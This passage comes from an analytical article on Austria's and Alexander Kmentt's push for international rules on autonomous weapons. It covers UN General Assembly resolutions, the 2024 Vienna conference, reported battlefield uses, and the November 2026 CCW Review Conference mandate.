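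Ford also doubted that anyone could define autonomous weapons well enough to ban them. He described human control as a continuum, since even a fighter pilot who pulls the trigger relies on software to know what is around him.

Supporters of a treaty have a decent answer to the problem of definitions. Sauer thinks it was a mistake from the start to try to define a class of weapons, because almost any weapon can be given autonomous functions. He wants states to agree instead on what people must do when they use force, with stricter requirements for a tank's gun in a city than for a ship's defences at sea. Kmentt and the other speakers at the 2024 webinar also agreed that a treaty should focus on the human role, because the technology changes so quickly.

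They say less about how to check compliance. Sauer concedes that nobody can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input. Austria wants regular reviews of how states carry out the rules but does not say who would inspect what, and Kmentt does not discuss verification in his article or his 2026 talk. He could point out that treaties can matter without it. Ford says the United States feels bound by the ban on biological weapons, which has no verification system. But this argument applies only to states that already take their obligations seriously.

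### Is it already too late to act early?

Kmentt has stressed urgency throughout. "If we wait too long, we are really going to regret it," he told the New York Times in November 2023. He predicted that the weapons would soon be cheap and everywhere, and that people would ask why nobody had acted in time. In May 2025 he told Reuters that time was "really running out". The reasoning is that a state gives up an option more readily than a weapon it has bought and trained with. The speakers at the April 2024 webinar also recommended agreeing on red lines in advance instead of trying to prohibit something already in use.

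By April 2026 Kmentt was telling governments that autonomous weapons and AI in military decision-making were "no science-fiction" but a reality. The two are different, however. Israel has reportedly used a program in Gaza that suggests targets to an officer, but this is not evidence that any weapon has chosen its own target.

On a broad definition, his statement about the weapons has long been true. The Israeli Harpy, which hunts radars much like the munition described above, selects and attacks targets without human supervision, and ships have carried automatic defences against missiles for decades. Better computer vision now lets armies use autonomy against many more kinds of target. A Reuters story carried by KSL reported that the Future of Life Institute had tracked about 200 autonomous systems deployed in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. They included some 3,000 Russian Veter drones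 that could find and attack targets on their own. These figures describe what the weapons can do, not how soldiers have used them.

Reports of killings are rarer. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes an attack near Bakhmut around 2024, probably the first of its kind, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that his side just launched the drones, knowing that everything in the chosen area would die. If that is accurate, the attack fits the definition well, because software picked the victims within an area that people had chosen. However, a manufacturer has reasons to advertise what his product can do, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz links to an Ars Technica report from June 2026 whose headline calls the attack a one-time test.

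The evidence for the Zaporizhzhia case is stronger because investigators examined the drone. But the people it killed do not seem to have been its target. It hit a building on its way to some fuel tanks, and an ordinary cruise missile could have failed in the same way. The case shows that an army has sent a weapon with no link to a human operator into a city and that civilians died, but not that a machine chose to kill people, which is the concern of Kmentt's ethical argument.

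Kmentt was right that autonomous weapons are in use, although two incidents are far from the widespread use he warned about in 2023. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to "growing reports" of deployment, and Keaten's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) quotes a warning from the UN and the Red Cross that the risks "have intensified". Deployment makes rules more necessary but probably harder to agree on. In 2023 Kmentt was mostly asking governments not to start using these weapons, whereas some would now have to change weapons they are already using in a war.

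## How did he and Austria pursue a treaty, and with what result?

By 2022 the expert group in Geneva had existed for more than five years and was still not drafting a treaty. Austria stayed in the group but also began to gather support in New York. It started with a joint statement on autonomous weapons that year, for which Kmentt's department won the support of 70 states. The statement was not binding, but it gave Austria a list of governments that might vote for a resolution.

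### Three resolutions and a conference

Austria and ten other countries introduced the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. By Kmentt's account, the group included Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Switzerland. None of its members had nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 78/241 on 22 December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. It only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the weapons and write a report. A government could vote for that without favouring a treaty, and the report gave Austria a basis for further work the following year.

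Austria then held a conference called "Humanity at the Crossroads" in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. By Austria's count, more than 1,000 people took part, including delegates from 144 states, which is more states than belong to the CCW. Costa Rica, Luxembourg, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Trinidad and Tobago had already hosted regional conferences, and all except Luxembourg were among the 16 countries that tabled the next resolution in the UN General Assembly.

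According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Kmentt and Costa Rica's ambassador in Geneva co-moderated one of the conference's panels, on how the handling of these weapons will shape relations between people and technology.

Austria, as chair, wrote a summary instead of having the delegates negotiate a text, and sent it to the Secretary-General as material for his report. The summary covered human control, accountability, compliance with international law and the ethical objections. Because the delegates did not have to agree on it, Austria could keep points that a delegation in Geneva might have struck out, but it also did not commit any of the 144 states to anything.

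In October 2023, the Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross called for states to conclude a treaty by 2026. Austria called that year "an appropriate target date" in its 2024 submission. Twelve days before the Vienna conference, the Austrian parliament passed an all-party motion urging the government to keep working for a treaty.

In December 2024 the Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for informal consultations in New York on the Secretary-General's report. Diplomats held them in May 2025 but had no power to decide anything. Kmentt credits the consultations with giving the chair of the Geneva group a more diverse and comprehensive view of the subject. His claim seems fair, since the chair was writing the draft that the group worked on, and many countries in New York either had no seat in Geneva or had too few diplomats to take part there.

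By October 2025, 21 countries were tabling the annual draft resolution in the UN General Assembly, including Cuba, Kazakhstan and Venezuela. The new resolution went further than those of 2023 and 2024 by calling on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition of campaign groups. The United States, which had not opposed the earlier resolutions, voted against this one.

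Support was growing in Geneva too. In September 2025 Brazil had read out a statement for 39 parties to the CCW, with Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand joining as observers. These 42 states, all named in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), are the ones campaigners often cite. They said they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the chair's draft. Two months later, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a working paper on behalf of 44 states. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and Samoa were no longer on the list.

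### One forum or several?

Kmentt argues that no single forum can cover every issue these weapons raise. An expert group on the law of armed conflict has little to offer on their use by border guards in peacetime, and he considers the risk of accidental escalation clearly a matter for the First Committee. He also points out that only a few countries are developing the technology, while every country will live with the consequences. Austria has also taken the subject to the Human Rights Council, and when Kmentt spoke in April 2026, Austria was a candidate for a seat on the Security Council.

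Kmentt also had a tactical reason for pursuing the resolutions, which he said had "formulated clear expectations" of the expert group. A delegation that blocks a text in Geneva can present this as a disagreement among specialists, but that is harder after some 160 governments have voted for progress. He hoped the Geneva draft would become the basis for negotiations, and he did not propose the Assembly as a replacement for the CCW. He accepted that the concerns of the few hesitant countries had to be addressed.

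One objection is that this splits the work. Small foreign ministries have to staff two sets of meetings, and a government that dislikes a compromise in one city can hold out for a better one in the other. Russia says only the CCW should handle the subject. Britain's delegate did not criticise the New York talks in September 2026 but asked for a process within the CCW that draws on legal, military and technical expertise and preserves the consensus reached there.

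A more serious worry is that the military powers will drop out. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, explains that if China, Russia and North Korea stayed outside a treaty that Japan had joined, it would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs. The Japanese government told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules, not legally binding ones, and that all the countries with advanced technology should take part.

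Some observers and former military officials want governments to consider a new process outside the consensus framework, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The landmine and cluster munition treaties came about this way.

The fear of losing the military powers is reasonable, but staying in the CCW would not solve the problem, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, for example, 111 of the 128 parties had joined the one on blinding lasers. Russia could spend years weakening a protocol on autonomous weapons, let it pass and never ratify it. The CCW may still be worth something because it keeps the powers talking. Reto Wollenmann, who advises the Swiss foreign ministry on AI and security, told the Swiss weekly WOZ, in *Killerroboter* (2026), that it is one of the last processes in humanitarian law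 where the United States, China and Russia still work together, which he considers valuable in itself given the state of world politics.

### What the experts agreed in September

The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, In den Bosch, had first put forward a draft in 2024, and governments had argued over it for two and a half years. He presented the final version to the CCW's parties a week later and called it "a monumental result".

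Under the text, states using the weapons are to keep them within a responsible human chain of command, and responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine. States are to place suitable limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area, and to make it possible to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. They are also to guard against biased data and "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

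Much of this resembles the conditions for human control that Austria had proposed. Austria also wanted to ban weapons that behave unpredictably and weapons that target people. The first ban had wide support, but the group agreed on neither, and both are missing from the final text. The Red Cross complained in a working paper that the experts had failed to settle what to prohibit or restrict and had mostly restated general principles of IHL.

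Austria lost a smaller argument over the word "lethal". It wanted to drop the word because humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death, but the agreed description covers weapons that can kill.

In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) had urged governments to ensure the draft was "only strengthened, not cut down or weakened", but the late deletions that Austria complained about weakened it. Austria's delegate still told the other parties that the text was a solid basis and that it was time to negotiate a protocol. The delegate said that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not resolve any of the open points.

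### How many states want a treaty?

The First Committee passed the next resolution on 29 October 2026 by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. It called on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained.

The new draft received 163 votes in the First Committee, seven more than the 156 for the 2025 draft, although the new text asked for more. The 164 votes in 2025 were cast in the full Assembly, where more delegations often take part, so that total is not directly comparable with the 163.

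At the Review Conference three weeks later, the usual count of states supporting a binding instrument was about 100. Halfway through the week, the campaign published the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters reported around 100 states, and the Swiss report reproduced by Ziegler nearly 100. These figures are lower than 163 partly because the CCW has far fewer members than the Assembly, and partly because the October resolution referred to "an instrument", which could be a set of guidelines, rather than to binding rules. The count of about 100 is therefore the better measure of support for what Austria was asking for. If all these states belong to the CCW, they make up more than three quarters of its members.

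### Rival proposals for November

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In September, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had told a preparatory meeting that the conference was the "clearest path available" for states to decide to negotiate a binding instrument. Her appeal appears in the automatic transcript of the opening session, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026).

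In a paper dated 13 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for the group to meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year. Governments would settle the open questions during the negotiations instead of discussing them again first. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, also asked for urgent work towards binding rules.

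The United States had already argued in a paper of 4 November that a non-binding text would be best because governments could revise it as the technology changed and apply it immediately, without waiting for ratification. It also repeated its earlier arguments about civilian safety and said again that no new law was needed. Its proposal to take until the end of 2029 to complete the first version weakens its argument about speed. A protocol drafted in 2027 might have entered into force by then, though states would first have had to adopt it by consensus.

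| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Mandate adopted | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

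Russia wanted less than the United States did. In September, according to the United Nations transcript, the Russian delegate had told the parties that the expert group "should remain a forum for discussions" and that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war. China supported developing rules within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone, but took no position on a binding text.

The large European states did not act together. France and Germany had joined the 2025 statement in favour of negotiations, which put them closer to Austria than to the United States, although the word "instrument" left open whether the result had to be a treaty. Neither signed the seven-country paper. Britain had not joined the 2025 statement either. In September its delegate asked for a mandate that could "command broad support", which Austria's proposal was unlikely to get as long as the United States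 and Russia opposed it.

### A week behind closed doors

The conference began with a dispute over who could speak. Russia had complained since 2022 that observers were using CCW meetings to make political accusations against it. In September it had agreed to the usual rules for the preparatory meeting only, on condition that observer organisations kept to their specialist subjects. In November it demanded a rule change to stop observers such as the European Union from speaking.

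The parties never resolved this. They did not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the usual purpose of a review conference. From Tuesday, delegates discussed autonomous weapons in informal sessions closed to the public.

Some of the bargaining had started by then. At a reception on the first evening, Wollenmann showed a Peruvian colleague a paragraph he had just written on his phone. It would open the way to negotiations and let states decide later whether the result should be legally or only politically binding. The Peruvian nodded, and Wollenmann then tested it with the American and Russian representatives, WOZ reported.

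The final text follows his idea of postponing the question of legal force but no longer includes the word "negotiate". Diplomats told Reuters that they had spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words. The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday, 21 November.

### Two more years

The parties formally endorsed the September text and told the expert group to turn it into an instrument, by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to set out how the principles and requirements of IHL apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs to be codified or developed further. It is to report to the parties in 2028 and recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether they should adopt it as a binding protocol.

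This is some progress on the previous mandate, which gave the group three years to formulate elements. The group now has two years to write the document itself, a task that goes beyond the discussions Russia had wanted to continue. The United States got the ten meeting days a year it wanted, but the deadline is shorter than it had proposed and there is no guarantee that the text will be non-binding. Austria and its partners got a document to work on and a deadline, but no decision to negotiate a treaty. The 2026 target that Austria had endorsed is out of reach.

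Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, told reporters that multilateral diplomacy could "still deliver concrete results". The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity but saw the large majority in favour of negotiations as a strong signal. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

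Reuters did not name this diplomat or quote Kmentt in its report. In April Kmentt had hoped that the group's text would become the basis for negotiations and that the Review Conference would agree on a way forward. The parties did agree on one and made the text the basis of the next stage, but they have not agreed to call that stage a negotiation.

The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will brief the parties that November. The group must adopt its report by consensus, so a single government can block a recommendation for a binding protocol.
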